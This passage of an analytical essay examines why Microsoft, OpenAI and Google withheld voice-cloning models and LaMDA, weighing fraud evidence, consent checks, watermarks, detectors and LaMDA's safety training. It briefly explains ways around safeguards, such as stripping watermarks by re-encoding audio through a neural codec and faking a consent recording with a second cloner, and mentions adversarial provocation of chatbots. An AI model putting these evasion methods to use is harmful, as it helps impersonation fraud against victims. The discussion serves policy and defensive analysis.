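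So the tests support only the narrower claim that short clips of clean, read speech can pass for real. A fraudster may have only a noisy clip from social media, and Microsoft says that noise and sample quality affect the result. But a frightened parent on a bad phone line is much easier to fool than a paid listener, so a voice-cloning model can be dangerous well before it reaches parity.

### Misuse as a reason for withholding

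Misuse means that a model works as intended and its user does the harm. A chatbot that invents an accusation has malfunctioned, and better engineering may fix it. But a voice cloner that helps a thief sound like somebody's daughter is working as designed, and improving it makes the fraud more convincing. The work that prepares it for sale can therefore also strengthen the case for withholding it.

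Voice cloning can help patients as well as thieves, and a developer cannot easily remove the danger while keeping the benefit. Jia and colleagues hoped to restore natural speech to people who had lost their voices, and Chen and colleagues mention people with aphasia or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis. A system that needs only a few seconds of an old recording is especially valuable to people who can no longer speak, because they cannot record new samples.

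The AudioLM and VALL-E 2 papers warn, in nearly the same words, that the models could be used to fool voice-identification systems or impersonate a particular person. Such warnings alone are weak evidence of why a company released or withheld a model. Fraud with a cloned voice poses little reputational risk to the company because it is so hard to trace, but political fakes pose more because journalists and investigators try hard to trace them.

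### Harm on record

The best-known political case happened in New Hampshire. On 21 January 2024, two days before the state's presidential primary, thousands of voters got a phone call in which an imitation of President Joe Biden's voice urged them to save their vote for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, admitted commissioning the calls and said he had wanted to warn people about AI. The Federal Communications Commission fined him $6 million, but a jury acquitted him of criminal charges in June 2025. No one knows how many people stayed home because of the calls.

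In February 2023 the journalist Joseph Cox, testing his own account at Lloyds Bank, used a clone of his voice to get through the bank's automated voice check. Documented thefts by this method are much harder to find, perhaps because they are rare or because banks have little reason to publicise them.

The most useful official figures on fraud in general come from the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3), whose annual report covered AI for the first time in April 2026. The *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) lists 22,364 AI-related complaints with losses of $893 million, about 4 per cent of the $20.9 billion that people reported losing to internet crime in 2025. Older adults lost $352 million of the AI-related total, according to AARP, an organisation for older Americans.

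Very little of this money is clearly linked to cloned voices. iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats* reports that $632 million went to investment scams, where the AI may have been a chatbot or a fake video of a celebrity. "Distress scams", in which a scammer uses a relative's cloned voice to beg for money, took just over $5 million, less than 1 per cent of the AI-related total. Other categories mix cloned voices with other tools. Businesses lost more than $30 million to payment fraud that involved AI-written emails or executives' cloned voices. SecureWorld's *FBI* (2026) adds about $13 million for employment fraud, in which applicants used fake voices or video in online job interviews.

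The count is probably too low. IC3 uses "AI Related" as a label that can be added to a complaint about another crime, and SecureWorld points out that the figures include only cases where the victim noticed the AI and reported it. Victims are less likely to notice a better clone. Some may also report AI wrongly, because they would rather blame a perfect clone than admit they mistook a stranger for a grandson. Even if the real losses from distress scams were a hundred times the recorded figure, they would be about $500 million, or 2.4 per cent of all reported losses.

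Voice cloning does not explain every rise in impersonation. Complaints about people posing as government officials went from 17,367 in 2024 to 32,424 in 2025, and losses nearly doubled to $798 million. But most victims have never heard the official's voice, so the caller does not need to copy it.

Microsoft and OpenAI were withholding their models in 2024, before the FBI published any of these figures. They acted on a forecast of harm. The recorded losses neither confirm nor refute that forecast, partly because the fraudsters did not have access to the companies' models.

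### Consent checks and blocked voices

The most direct safeguard is to ask the speaker for permission. Chen and colleagues write that a system used in the real world should ensure that speakers approve the use of their voices. OpenAI made its Voice Engine test partners agree to get the original speaker's explicit approval and to tell listeners that the voice was AI-generated. Contract terms like these can work with a few known partners, but a service with millions of customers would need an automatic check.

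A consent check can ask the speaker to read out a new sentence and then compare the recording with the sample. An impostor could get around this by producing the sentence with another voice cloner, and speaker-recognition software alone may not detect it. In 2018 tests by Jia and colleagues, such software usually matched a clone to the person whose voice was copied. It reliably told the two apart only when it also had examples of the cloned voice to compare. A consent check therefore also needs a way to detect synthetic speech.

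A developer can also refuse to clone certain people's voices. In March 2024, OpenAI proposed a "no-go voice list" to block voices too similar to those of prominent figures. Such a list might have stopped the Biden calls if the service behind them had used one, but it wouldn't prevent someone from cloning the voice of a grandson who isn't famous.

Long lists of blocked voices also produce false matches. The speaker-recognition software in the 2018 study had an error rate of about 1 per cent on real recordings from LibriSpeech. If a service used it to compare each new sample with 100 blocked voices, it would raise about one false alarm per sample on average. Newer software is more accurate. A stricter threshold would also reduce false alarms, but it would miss more real matches.

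OpenAI limited GPT-4o to preset voices recorded by professional actors. This makes the model much harder to abuse, but it also means the model cannot recreate the voices of patients who have lost theirs.

### Watermarks

A watermark is a signal hidden in generated audio that people cannot hear but a matching detector can find. OpenAI uses watermarks for Voice Engine. According to *LambdaMark* (2026), a practical watermark must survive ordinary editing and deliberate attempts to remove it. It should also be "radioactive", meaning that it remains detectable in the output of another model trained on the marked audio.

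An attacker can try to remove a watermark by passing the audio through a neural codec, the kind of program VALL-E 2 uses. The codec converts the speech into codes and rebuilds it from them, and the hidden signal may not survive. *CRAW* (2026) reports that this significantly degrades existing watermarks and proposes one trained against such attacks. In its developers' tests, LambdaMark was the only watermark to withstand every removal attack. These are improvements, but attackers can try methods that the developers did not.

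Even a watermark that nobody can remove only identifies audio from models that add it, so a recording without one may still be fake. A company can watermark everything its own servers produce, but anyone who has the weights can run the model without that step. They can also skip consent checks and remove blocks on particular voices. A company worried about misuse therefore has a reason to keep the weights private, even if it lets customers use the model.

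### Detectors

A detector looks for traces of synthetic speech and doesn't need a watermark. Google trained one for AudioLM that was right 98.6 per cent of the time on equal numbers of real and generated clips, although human listeners did no better than chance. In the blog post *Being bold on AI means being responsible from the start*, Google senior vice-president Manyika (2023) rounded this to "nearly 99% accuracy" and said it applied to Google's own model. Because the detector was trained on AudioLM's output, its score is weak evidence of how well it would recognise speech from other systems.

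An accuracy of 98.6 per cent would also be too low for screening phone calls. Suppose that one call in 1,000 uses a cloned voice and that the detector makes mistakes equally often on real and cloned speech. In 100,000 calls, it would catch about 99 of the 100 clones but flag about 1,400 genuine callers.

Detectors do much worse outside the laboratory. When researchers tested leading detectors on fakes that had circulated in 2024, the detectors' AUC scores fell by about half, according to *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026). AUC measures how reliably a detector ranks fakes above real recordings. A perfect detector scores 1 and random guessing scores 0.5, so a detector that loses half of a high score is close to guessing.

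New voice cloners are a large part of why detectors fail. *AUDETER* (2025) found that detectors are notably less accurate on more recent speech systems. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a detector on eight systems absent from its training data, and its performance collapsed. According to the study, detectors learn to spot the small flaws that particular vocoders leave, and newer designs leave different ones.

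More training data helps, but *Why Speech Deepfake Detectors Won't Generalize* (2025) argues that it cannot solve the problem, because new systems and recording conditions keep appearing and cloned speech is getting harder to distinguish from real speech. The AudioLM result suggests that detectors can still tell the two apart even when people cannot. A more immediate obstacle is that most detectors need the complete recording, whereas someone talking to a fraudster needs a warning during the call.

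Some protections work even when nobody detects the clone. When OpenAI previewed Voice Engine, one of its stated goals was to end voice-based authentication for bank accounts. If a bank stops accepting voices as passwords, a cloned voice can't unlock an account, however good it is and whoever made it. Families will still recognise each other by voice, but they can check who is calling by hanging up and ringing the relative's usual number.

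## The voice-cloning systems that Microsoft, OpenAI and Google held back

Microsoft, OpenAI and Google each sold or published part of their voice technology but withheld, for a time, the ability to copy a particular person's voice. By late 2026 all three had sold that ability too, under conditions. They differed in how long they waited, what they lost by waiting and how clearly they gave misuse as the reason.

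### Custom Neural Voice and VALL-E 2

Microsoft debated its voice cloner, Custom Neural Voice, for more than two years before fully releasing it in February 2021. Natasha Crampton, the company's chief responsible AI officer, told Reuters that Microsoft had to weigh restoring the speech of people with impairments against risks such as political deepfakes. To buy the product, customers needed verified consent from the person whose voice they wanted to copy, and approval from a team that included "Responsible AI Champs", staff trained in company policy.

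The conditions are better evidence of Microsoft's motive than the delay is. A company that is only waiting for its software to work doesn't need proof of consent, and turning customers away costs money for as long as the product is on sale. The delay is harder to interpret because, although Crampton described an ethical debate, engineers may have been improving the software for some of that time, and nobody outside Microsoft knows how much the company could have sold in 2019.

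In 2024 Microsoft researchers announced VALL-E 2, the model whose short clips of read speech could pass for real recordings. They published the method and some samples but did not release the model. Microsoft called it "purely a research project" and said it had no plans to put the model into a product or open it to the public. In the same statement, Microsoft repeated the paper's warning about impersonation.

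Microsoft discussed this risk and its withholding of the model under the same heading, "Ethics Statement", but did not write that one was the reason for the other. The shared heading makes it easy to connect the two, and the press did. PC Gamer, for example, ran the headline *Microsoft's latest speech generator is so good it's afraid to release it*.

Other explanations fit at least as well as safety. Many research models never become products, and Microsoft had already been selling a voice cloner for three years, so it probably gave up few sales by not releasing VALL-E 2. Its decision is therefore weak evidence of a safety motive, despite the headlines. The published paper does count against commercial secrecy, since a rival with 16 graphics chips and enough audiobooks could follow the method.

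### VibeVoice

By contrast, another Microsoft team openly released its model, VibeVoice-TTS, a year later, on 25 August 2025. The model turns a script into as much as 90 minutes of conversation among up to four speakers, which suits podcasts. On the project's page, *VibeVoice*, Microsoft warns that such speech can be used for impersonation, fraud and disinformation, and says the model is intended only for research and development.

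According to *vibevoice-models*, a page that hosts copies of the models, Microsoft's safeguards for the release included a spoken notice that AI had generated the audio, an inaudible watermark, and request logs for spotting abuse. None of these checks whether a speaker agreed to have their voice copied, although Microsoft had written that a version of VALL-E 2 for real-world use should include such a check. The logs are also of little use once people have downloaded the weights.

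On 5 September, eleven days after the release, Microsoft withdrew the code. It had found people using the tool "in ways inconsistent with the stated intent", but it did not say what they had done. Microsoft at first wrote that it had disabled the project's repository until it was confident that "out-of-scope use is no longer possible". It later replaced this with a notice that said only that it had removed the text-to-speech code.

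Microsoft could not have met the original condition, because it no longer controlled the model. The day before the withdrawal, someone had uploaded a copy of the largest version, which has seven billion parameters, and other users were keeping the deleted code in their own repository. Microsoft had disabled the online trial, but in May 2026 its page still linked to the weights of a version with 1.5 billion parameters.

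A commercial motive seems unlikely to explain why Microsoft withdrew VibeVoice, because copies were already circulating under a licence that let anyone use them, so the withdrawal protected very little revenue. On 4 September, one day before the withdrawal, Microsoft's *What's new in Azure AI Foundry* (2025) listed VibeVoice as "coming soon" to the company's AI platform for business customers. Planning to sell the model would have given Microsoft a reason to stop giving it away, but the listing looks more like the work of a sales team that didn't know what the researchers were about to do.

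Misuse explains the timing much better. Microsoft acted soon after it saw what users were doing, and it gave up some of the credit for an open release. It never described the abuse, so it is impossible to tell whether it was worried about victims or about its own reputation. It continued to release open speech models. In December 2025 it released VibeVoice-Realtime, a smaller model with half a billion parameters, and soon added a range of English voices and ready-made voices in nine other languages.

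VibeVoice also shows that a large company's attitude to risk can vary between models, so its caution over one is a poor guide to how it will treat the next. Microsoft debated Custom Neural Voice for more than two years and then vetted its buyers, but it let anyone download VibeVoice.

### Voice Engine

OpenAI's case has the fullest public record. The company used Voice Engine in its own products from 2023 but gave almost no one else access to its voice-copying function.

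| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| Late 2022 | Developed Voice Engine |
| September 2023 | Used it for spoken replies in ChatGPT |
| November 2023 | Offered developers six preset voices through its API |
| Late 2023 | Began private tests of voice copying with a few partners |
| 7 March 2024 | Had planned to launch the function as "Custom Voices", but postponed it |
| 29 March 2024 | Announced the private tests and declined to release the function widely |
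| December 2025 | Announced broader access to Custom Voices, for "eligible customers" only |

OpenAI made each of the six preset voices from a 15-second recording of a professional actor. Developers were therefore paying for cloned voices but could not use the function that made them. OpenAI probably did not withhold that function simply because it was unfinished. Voice Engine worked well enough for ChatGPT, though it may still have copied some amateur recordings badly.

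OpenAI's postponed launch supports the same conclusion. BGR's *ChatGPT delayed a feature that people shouldn’t be allowed to use anyway* (2025), drawing on TechCrunch's reporting, describes a plan to admit 100 developers whose apps had a "social benefit" or used the technology in innovative and responsible ways. OpenAI had already set prices, which BGR considered extremely cheap. Three weeks after the planned launch date, OpenAI announced only a preview, with no way to sign up.

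In its announcement, *Navigating the Challenges and Opportunities of Synthetic Voices* (2024), OpenAI attributed its caution to the potential for misuse and added that the risks were "especially top of mind in an election year". It named five partners. One translated videos while keeping the speaker's voice, and another was developing training for community health workers in Kenya. Doctors at a Rhode Island health system had restored the voice of a young patient with a brain tumour, using audio from a video she had recorded for a school project. OpenAI barred its partners from building tools that let individual users create their own voices.

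OpenAI probably lost some business by holding back. Startups were already selling voice cloning, as the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI holds back public release of tech that can clone someone's voice* (2024). One of them, ElevenLabs, was valued at $1.1 billion in January 2024, about a year after its first public version, according to Entrepreneur. A valuation is only a guess about future profits, but this one suggests that investors saw a valuable market. OpenAI left most of that market to others for another 21 months. It could more easily accept the lost business because it was still earning money from ChatGPT and the preset voices.

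OpenAI also kept restricting voice cloning after rivals had released their own versions, which many companies would not have done. This is evidence of concern for safety, but a famous company has more to lose from a scandal than a startup, so reputation could also explain it. BGR suggests that OpenAI may have wanted to avoid controversy in an election year, and the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire had come only two months before the preview. But fear of an election scandal cannot have been the whole reason, because in May 2025, six months after the American election, only a short list of partners could use Voice Engine.

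When OpenAI announced the preview, it said that any broadly deployed service should check that the original speaker is knowingly adding their voice, and should block voices too similar to those of prominent people. This commitment is firmer than the one it made when it withheld GPT-2, because outsiders can compare it with what happened later.

By October 2026 the first condition was in place. OpenAI's customers must upload a recording of the speaker reading a set consent sentence, and the voice has to match the sample. OpenAI's developer guide does not mention a list of blocked voices, though the company might prefer not to advertise one. OpenAI has also arguably not begun the broad deployment that the conditions were meant for, since customers must go through its sales team to copy a voice from a recording, and each organisation can create at most 20 of these voices.

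OpenAI's post *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) says the company limits Custom Voices to eligible customers to ensure safe use. The same post recommends the feature to organisations that want to speak to customers in their own "brand voice". OpenAI's guide does not explain who counts as eligible. The sales team may be screening for trustworthy customers, large ones or both, and an outsider could not easily tell which.

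### Google's voice systems

Google first responded to the problem by changing the technology. In 2019 it introduced Translatotron, which turns speech in one language directly into speech in another and can keep the speaker's voice. The system used a separate speaker encoder like the one in Google's 2018 voice cloner, so someone could give it one person's speech and a recording of someone else, and get the translation in the second person's voice. Jia, Ramanovich and colleagues (2021) called this "a concern for production deployment" in *Translatotron 2*.

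The researchers used voice cloning only to train the new version, Translatotron 2. They took recordings in one language and had a voice cloner produce English translations in the same speakers' voices. From these pairs, the model learned to keep whatever voice it heard. A single encoder now captured both the words and the voice, so users could not enter a separate recording of somebody else. Jia and Ramanovich (2021) explained in *High-Quality, Robust and Responsible Direct Speech-to-Speech Translation* that users could not direct the trained model to reproduce another person's voice. To fake a statement by a politician, a user would first need a recording of the politician making it in another language.

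Google's researchers found it reassuring in 2018 that software could nearly always tell their clones from real speakers. But in ASVspoof 2019, a public test of methods for detecting fake speech, clips from a cloner of the same kind were difficult to detect. The Translatotron 2 paper cites this finding and gives avoiding misuse as the reason for the redesign.

Google seems to have sacrificed very little in the redesign. Translatotron 2 translated much better than the original, and the new method also let it keep two people's voices distinct when they took turns speaking, without labels for who was speaking when. Engineers who didn't care about misuse might have chosen the same design, so the redesign doesn't show how much Google would have sacrificed for safety.

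Google was vaguer about AudioLM, the 2022 system that could continue a recording in the same voice. It published the method and trained a detector for its output, then said *AudioLM* was for research and that there were "no plans to release it more broadly at this time". As with VALL-E 2, this is only a statement of plans. In 2023, Google Research's *SoundStorm* described a faster successor. The researchers checked that the same detector still recognised the new system's output, and argued that the system was therefore unlikely to add to the risks they had already discussed.

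Google did bring the research to the public in products within about two years. In October 2024 Google DeepMind (2024) described AudioLM as part of the work behind several products, including one in which two AI hosts chat about material that a user supplies. Users could not make the hosts imitate a particular person's voice.

Google limited access when it first offered to reproduce real people's voices. In May 2023 Manyika presented Universal Translator, an experimental dubbing service that translates a speaker's voice and adjusts the lip movements to match. Google let only authorised partners use it, and Manyika gave the risk from "bad actors" as the reason. This explanation is more direct than the one Google gave for AudioLM, but it comes from a senior executive's post about how responsible Google is, so it deserves some caution.

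Google Cloud's *Chirp 3* documents a later service that copied a voice from a recording of about ten seconds. In December 2025 the service was still in private preview everywhere Google offered it. The speaker had to read a consent sentence identical to OpenAI's except for the company's name. Once Google admitted a customer, that customer could create up to ten copied voices a minute, with no cap on the total.

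An impostor could use another voice cloner to fake the sentence a speaker records to give consent, so a company worried about misuse has good reason to approve customers as well as recordings.

Google relaxed its approach in September 2026, when it announced two new speech models (Rechis and Cowen, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 text-to-speech says hello*). The models can clone a voice from 30 seconds of audio after a consent check (Constantin, 2026, *Gemini 3.8 TTS can design voices from prompts and clone them*). Developers can use both models through Google's ordinary tools (Keverenge, 2026, *Gemini can now clone your voice and perform scripts like an actor*). They can save a cloned voice under a permanent ID or as a key (Google, *Voice replication*).

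The consent check alone cannot explain why Google opened the service, because Google had already required spoken consent during the private preview. Google may have added other protections, such as better monitoring, but competition had also grown. OpenAI had widened access nine months earlier, and customers of xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, can clone a voice from a clip of up to two minutes. Judging by what changed before the release, Google's decision looks at least partly commercial.

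Google does not offer voice copying in the European Economic Area, according to Actu Alt Plus' *Clonage de voix chez Google* (2026), a French report. People in France can still design a voice that belongs to nobody. European law is a more likely reason for this restriction than fraud, since fraudsters elsewhere can do as much harm with a cloned voice. If so, Google is protecting its business from legal trouble.

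### Is "too dangerous to release" just publicity?

PC Gamer wondered whether Microsoft's statement about VALL-E 2 reflected real concern or was "a clever marketing ruse". The suspicion is reasonable, because a company that withholds an impressive model can promote it without letting anyone test its claims. Microsoft announced "human parity" based on two datasets, and outsiders could hear only the clips it had selected. OpenAI applied to trademark the name Voice Engine ten days before it announced that it was holding the model back, and its announcement featured many grateful partners.

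PC Gamer's second point is harder to dismiss. People can imagine what criminals would do with a perfect voice cloner without building one, so why did Microsoft build it and decide only at the end not to release it to the public?

A decent answer to the second point is that researchers could also foresee the benefits to patients. They might reasonably build a model for those patients and then find no safe way to offer it to everyone. They might even want publicity for unselfish reasons, such as getting a warning heard. OpenAI used its preview to urge banks to stop accepting voices as passwords.

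Publicity explains why a company announces a model much better than it explains why the company withholds one. Releasing a voice cloner also attracts attention, and it brings in customers. OpenAI kept limiting access to voice copying long after Voice Engine made headlines in March 2024, giving up sales well after the press coverage had ended.

The withdrawal of VibeVoice is even harder to explain as marketing. Microsoft announced it in three sentences in a project log, without boasting about the model, and in effect admitted that it had released something it could not control.

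The objection is strongest against VALL-E 2, because Microsoft lost little by withholding it and got plenty of attention. But the company's own wording was fairly modest, and journalists reported its "no plans" to release the model as fear. PC Gamer acknowledged that it was paraphrasing when it wrote that Microsoft "basically" said this.

### Why restricted sales prove little

All three companies ended up selling voice cloning with restrictions. This is consistent with concern for victims, but also with wanting to keep control of a product. Vetting customers lets a company negotiate prices, see what customers are building, and avoid those most likely to embarrass it.

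The invented firm from the earlier example shows how little can be inferred. It expected to gain $100 million from a full release, with costs of $70 million to itself and harm of $80 million to outsiders. Suppose it could instead sell only to approved customers. This would reduce its gain to $40 million, but also reduce the chance of a serious failure from 0.2 to 0.02. The firm's own costs would then be $16 million (0.02 × 300 + 10), and the expected harm to outsiders would be $8 million (0.02 × 400).

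If the firm ignores other people's losses, it prefers the full release, which earns it 30, to the restricted sale, which earns it 24. If it gives those losses even a tenth of the weight of its own, it prefers the restricted sale, which is then worth 24 − 0.8 = 23.2, compared with 30 − 8 = 22 for the full release.

A firm with a famous name would also vet its customers, even if it cared nothing for outsiders, because a failure would cost it more. If a failure cost the firm 500 instead of 300, the full release would lose 10 and the restricted sale would earn 40 − 20 = 20.

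The example also suggests that a company would need some further reason to withhold a voice cloner completely, because the restricted sale would still be worth 24 − 8 = 16 even if the firm counted outsiders' losses in full. The company might doubt that its vetting would work nearly as well as the example assumes, or it might already have a similar product to sell, as Microsoft did when it kept VALL-E 2 in the laboratory.

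### Preset voices and copied voices

Comparing what a company sold with what it refused to sell at the same time gives better evidence. In November 2023 OpenAI sold speech from Voice Engine in six voices but would not sell it in a voice of the customer's choosing. It still makes a similar distinction. Any API customer can now have OpenAI create an imaginary voice from a written description, up to 100 voices per organisation, but must not ask for an imitation of a named person. Customers need approval to copy a voice from a recording.

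Most of the rival explanations don't fit this pattern well. Secrecy about methods doesn't explain it, because competitors can study a model's preset voices too. An unfinished product doesn't explain it either, at least for Voice Engine, since OpenAI had made the preset voices by copying actors. The obvious difference is that a copied voice belongs to a real person, and someone else could use it to impersonate them.

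Meta also held back its speech model, Voicebox. It announced Voicebox in June 2023 with a research paper and audio samples, but kept the model and its code private because of the risk of misuse. Meta was unusually willing to publish the weights of its language models, so a general habit of secrecy doesn't explain the decision well, and the company seems to have considered voices a special case.

Impersonation therefore mattered to these decisions, but it can hurt the company as well as the victim. A person whose voice is cloned without permission may sue, and a recording of the speaker giving consent is useful in court. Google Cloud tells customers that the consent sentence is there to comply with "legal and ethical guidelines". The companies may also have been protecting their reputations. Crampton mentioned political deepfakes and OpenAI mentioned elections, and political fakes are the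 misuse that most threatens a company's reputation.

Some of the precautions make more sense as protection for the public than for the company. A consent check covers the voices of private individuals as well as a president's, although a scam that used an unknown man's voice to defraud his grandmother would probably never be traced to the company. OpenAI also gained little from its appeal to banks, except perhaps less blame if it later released a voice cloner. The most natural explanation is that the companies had some concern for the public, though that may not have been enough without the fear of lawsuits and bad press.

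The risk of misuse explains what the companies held back better than it explains when they stopped holding it back. Cloned voices could still do harm in 2026, as they could in 2024, and detectors were struggling with the newer ones. One more cloner does add less danger when a fraudster can already choose among several, but verified consent, the main safeguard that OpenAI and Google now rely on, is not new. Microsoft already required it in 2021.

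## LaMDA: what Google built and declined to release

Unlike a voice cloner, a chatbot can easily harm a well-meaning user, for instance by insulting them or giving them false medical advice. From 2020, Google cited such problems when it kept its dialogue systems private. Google explained in papers and blog posts how it built these systems, but the account of who asked to release them and who refused comes mostly from one newspaper report that relies heavily on unnamed sources.

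### Meena, the first version

*How Google became cautious of AI and gave Microsoft an opening*, Fox Business' reprint of a March 2023 Wall Street Journal report, traces LaMDA to a side project that Daniel De Freitas, an engineer at YouTube, started in about 2018. He wanted to build a chatbot that imitated human conversation more closely than any earlier one. Around the same time, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, announced seven principles for the company's AI work after employees protested against a military contract. One principle was that AI should be "built and tested for safety".

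Google kept the chatbot, then named Meena, secret for years. Some employees worried about it because of Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft had to withdraw in 2016 after users goaded it into expressing support for Hitler.

In January 2020, the year after GPT-2, Google revealed Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters, but withheld its weights. *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues, 2020) describes training it on 40 billion words of public social-media conversations. The model learned to predict the next reply from up to seven earlier messages. In use, it generated 20 candidate replies and picked the most probable one.

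To measure how well Meena conversed, the researchers asked paid raters whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to what the other person had just said. "That's nice" makes sense as an answer to "I love tennis", but it would fit dozens of other remarks. The second question matters because a program that answered every question with "I don't know" and every statement with "ok" made sense 70 per cent of the time, even though none of its replies were specific.

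The sensibleness and specificity average, or SSA, is the average of the two percentages. In free conversation, Meena scored 79 per cent and people scored 86. Two older chatbots, Mitsuku and Cleverbot, scored 56 each.

The researchers also found that they could predict these scores without raters by using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts real text. Perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_i), where N is the number of word pieces in the text and p_i is the probability the model gave to the piece that came next. A model that always gives the right piece a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. The best version of Meena reached 10.2. Across versions, perplexity accounted for 93 per cent of the variation in SSA, which suggested that Google could improve a model's conversation simply by training it to predict text better.

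About a third of conversations with the basic version of Meena became repetitive towards the end. In one, Meena kept returning to the same joke about a scarecrow that was "outstanding in his field". The team wrote a rule that removed repeated replies.

SSA does not measure whether a reply is offensive or dangerous. The version that scored 79 per cent also had a filter for sensitive or toxic replies, so the published conversations show what Meena produced with the filter on.

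Adiwardana and Luong (2020) wrote in their announcement, *Towards a Conversational Agent that Can Chat About…Anything*, that Google was not releasing a research demo for the time being because of the challenges of safety and bias. They added that the company was weighing the risks and benefits of sharing the "model checkpoint" (the saved weights) and might share it in the coming months to help other researchers. Google never shared the weights.

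### From Meena to LaMDA

Noam Shazeer joined the project after the Meena paper. He was a Google engineer who had helped invent the Transformer, the network design behind most modern language models. The team gave the model more data and computing power and renamed it LaMDA, short for Language Model for Dialogue Applications.

Pichai presented LaMDA at Google's developer conference in May 2021 with two recorded conversations, in which the model answered questions as if it were the dwarf planet Pluto and then a paper aeroplane. Unnamed people briefed on the matter said researchers had prepared the examples only days earlier, after a last-minute demonstration for Pichai. Google's accompanying post, *LaMDA*, warned that such models can absorb biases, mirror hateful speech and repeat misleading information. It also said Google was working to add conversational abilities to more of its products,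 but gave no date.

Eight months later, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) published the technical details in *LaMDA*. The paper describes a family of models, the largest with 137 billion parameters, about 50 times as many as Meena. Google withheld the model but published much of the method, including the dimensions of the network, the mix of training data and the training time.

### How Google trained it

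Google first pre-trained LaMDA to predict the next piece of text, much as with GPT-2. It used 1.56 trillion words, nearly 40 times as many as for Meena. Half of the data came from conversations on public forums, and the rest included Wikipedia, other web pages and programming sites. Pre-training the largest model took 1,024 specialised chips almost 58 days.

A model trained only in this way imitates its training text, including the abuse. Google therefore fine-tuned LaMDA, training it further on a small amount of data rated by people. Crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, held 6,400 conversations with LaMDA on any topic they liked. Other workers then judged whether each reply was sensible, specific and interesting.

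For safety, Google collected another 8,000 conversations in which participants chatted naturally, raised sensitive subjects, or tried to provoke a bad reply. Three raters then checked each reply against a list of rules.

Google trained LaMDA to predict these ratings as well as to write replies, so a single network could grade its own drafts. In a conversation it generates several candidate replies and estimates how likely each is to be safe. The system discards any candidate below a set threshold and ranks the rest by

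3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

where each P is the model's estimate of the probability that raters would give the reply that label. Take two invented candidates. A bland reply with probabilities of 0.95, 0.2 and 0.05 scores 3.1, and a livelier one with 0.85, 0.8 and 0.3 scores 3.65, so the user sees the livelier reply. If its safety estimate had been below the threshold, though, the system would have removed it before the ranking, however witty it was.

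Google also used the same graders to clean the training data, keeping the best 800,000 of 2.5 million conversational turns and training the model further on those.

Google also fine-tuned LaMDA to look things up. It connected the model to a calculator, a translator and a search system, and collected examples in which crowdworkers researched the model's claims and corrected them. LaMDA first drafts a reply and can then write a query to check it before answering the user. If the draft gives the tennis player Rafael Nadal's age as 31 and the search returns 35, the model corrects the age. It can search several times before it answers.

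In one conversation, a user asked about the sculptor Rosalie Gascoigne, and LaMDA's draft reply included the claim that she had inspired the painter Joan Miró. This is very unlikely, because Miró was active until the late 1960s and Gascoigne's first solo exhibitions were in the early 1970s. Two searches found no support for the claim, so LaMDA replaced it with a remark about her work in Japanese flower arrangement and linked to the source.

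### What the scores measured

Google reported three main measures, including quality and safety. Quality combines sensibleness, specificity and interestingness. An interesting reply is witty, insightful or likely to catch someone's attention. Safety is the percentage of replies that break none of the safety rules. A reply passes a rule if at least two of three raters say it does.

Groundedness is the percentage of replies that an authoritative source supports, counting only replies that make a claim about the outside world. Informativeness is the number of those supported replies as a percentage of all replies. If 50 out of 100 replies make factual claims and sources support 35 of them, groundedness is 70 per cent and informativeness is 35 per cent. A grounded reply can still be false, because its source can be wrong.

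The table shows the percentages for the largest model.

| Measure | Pre-training only | After fine-tuning for quality and safety | With look-ups as well (LaMDA) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensibleness | 80.2 | 92.8 | 92.3 |
| Specificity | 49.8 | 77.1 | 79.0 |
| Interestingness | 15.8 | 23.2 | 25.7 |
| Safety | 88.0 | 94.6 | 95.2 |
| Groundedness | 57.9 | 67.9 | 73.2 |
| Informativeness | 41.3 | 50.5 | 62.3 |

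Fine-tuning cut the share of unsafe replies from 12 to 4.8 per cent. Making the model larger helped much less. After pre-training alone, the smallest model (two billion parameters) scored 84.8 for safety, about three points below the largest, which was nearly 70 times its size. Fine-tuning with a small amount of human feedback raised the small model's score to 93.8.

The safety test was deliberately hard. It used 1,458 turns from conversations in which participants had tried to provoke the model with hostile or leading messages, so 4.8 per cent means about 70 unsafe replies. Ordinary users would presumably get unsafe replies less often. But a public chatbot attracts people who enjoy provoking it, as Microsoft learned with Tay, and a million such messages would produce about 48,000 unsafe replies at this rate.

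For comparison, Google also asked crowdworkers to write replies that were safe, interesting and accurate. LaMDA came close to them on several measures and beat them on interestingness, but it was far behind on safety and groundedness. It scored higher on informativeness than people without search tools, but much lower than people with them.

Thoppilan and colleagues warn that the crowdworkers may be a weak standard, because they had little training and weren't rewarded for writing well. That makes it less impressive that LaMDA beat them on interestingness and more worrying that it fell short of them on safety.

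In the 2020 study of Meena, crowdworkers who answered the same 1,477 conversation openings as LaMDA scored 94 per cent for sensibleness and 69 for specificity, against LaMDA's 92.3 and 79. The two studies used different raters, so the small difference in sensibleness means little.

A single safety score also does not show which kinds of failure occurred. The rules covered instructions for violence, slurs and dangerous conspiracy theories, but also shocking profanity, advice about taxes, and taking sides for or against a political party. Some of these failures could injure someone, while others would mainly embarrass Google. The paper combines them into one number and acknowledges that this makes the rules hard to separate or weigh. An outsider cannot tell whether the remaining 4.8 per cent was mostly swearing or mostly bad medical advice.

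The rules follow two of Pichai's principles, on avoiding harm and unfair bias, so Google had a way to measure part of what it said it required of its AI. The paper doesn't set a score at which LaMDA would have been safe enough to release.

### The faults that remained

Google's researchers described several problems that fine-tuning had not solved. Crowdworkers who tried to provoke LaMDA usually found common faults and missed rare ones, which can be the most serious. All the participants were in the United States, and the rules reflected American norms, so the scores are weak evidence of how the model would behave elsewhere.

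Some biases appear only across many replies. In conversations about management, for instance, LaMDA might rarely refer to a woman as a chief executive. That pattern could reinforce a prejudice even though no individual sentence would break a rule.

The safety score also did not measure effects that build up slowly, such as a user becoming dependent on the chatbot. The paper largely leaves to later research whether LaMDA could exploit users' trust and what malicious people might do with it. It mentions that they might use LaMDA to damage someone's reputation by imitating that person's style of conversation, which is roughly the written equivalent of voice cloning.

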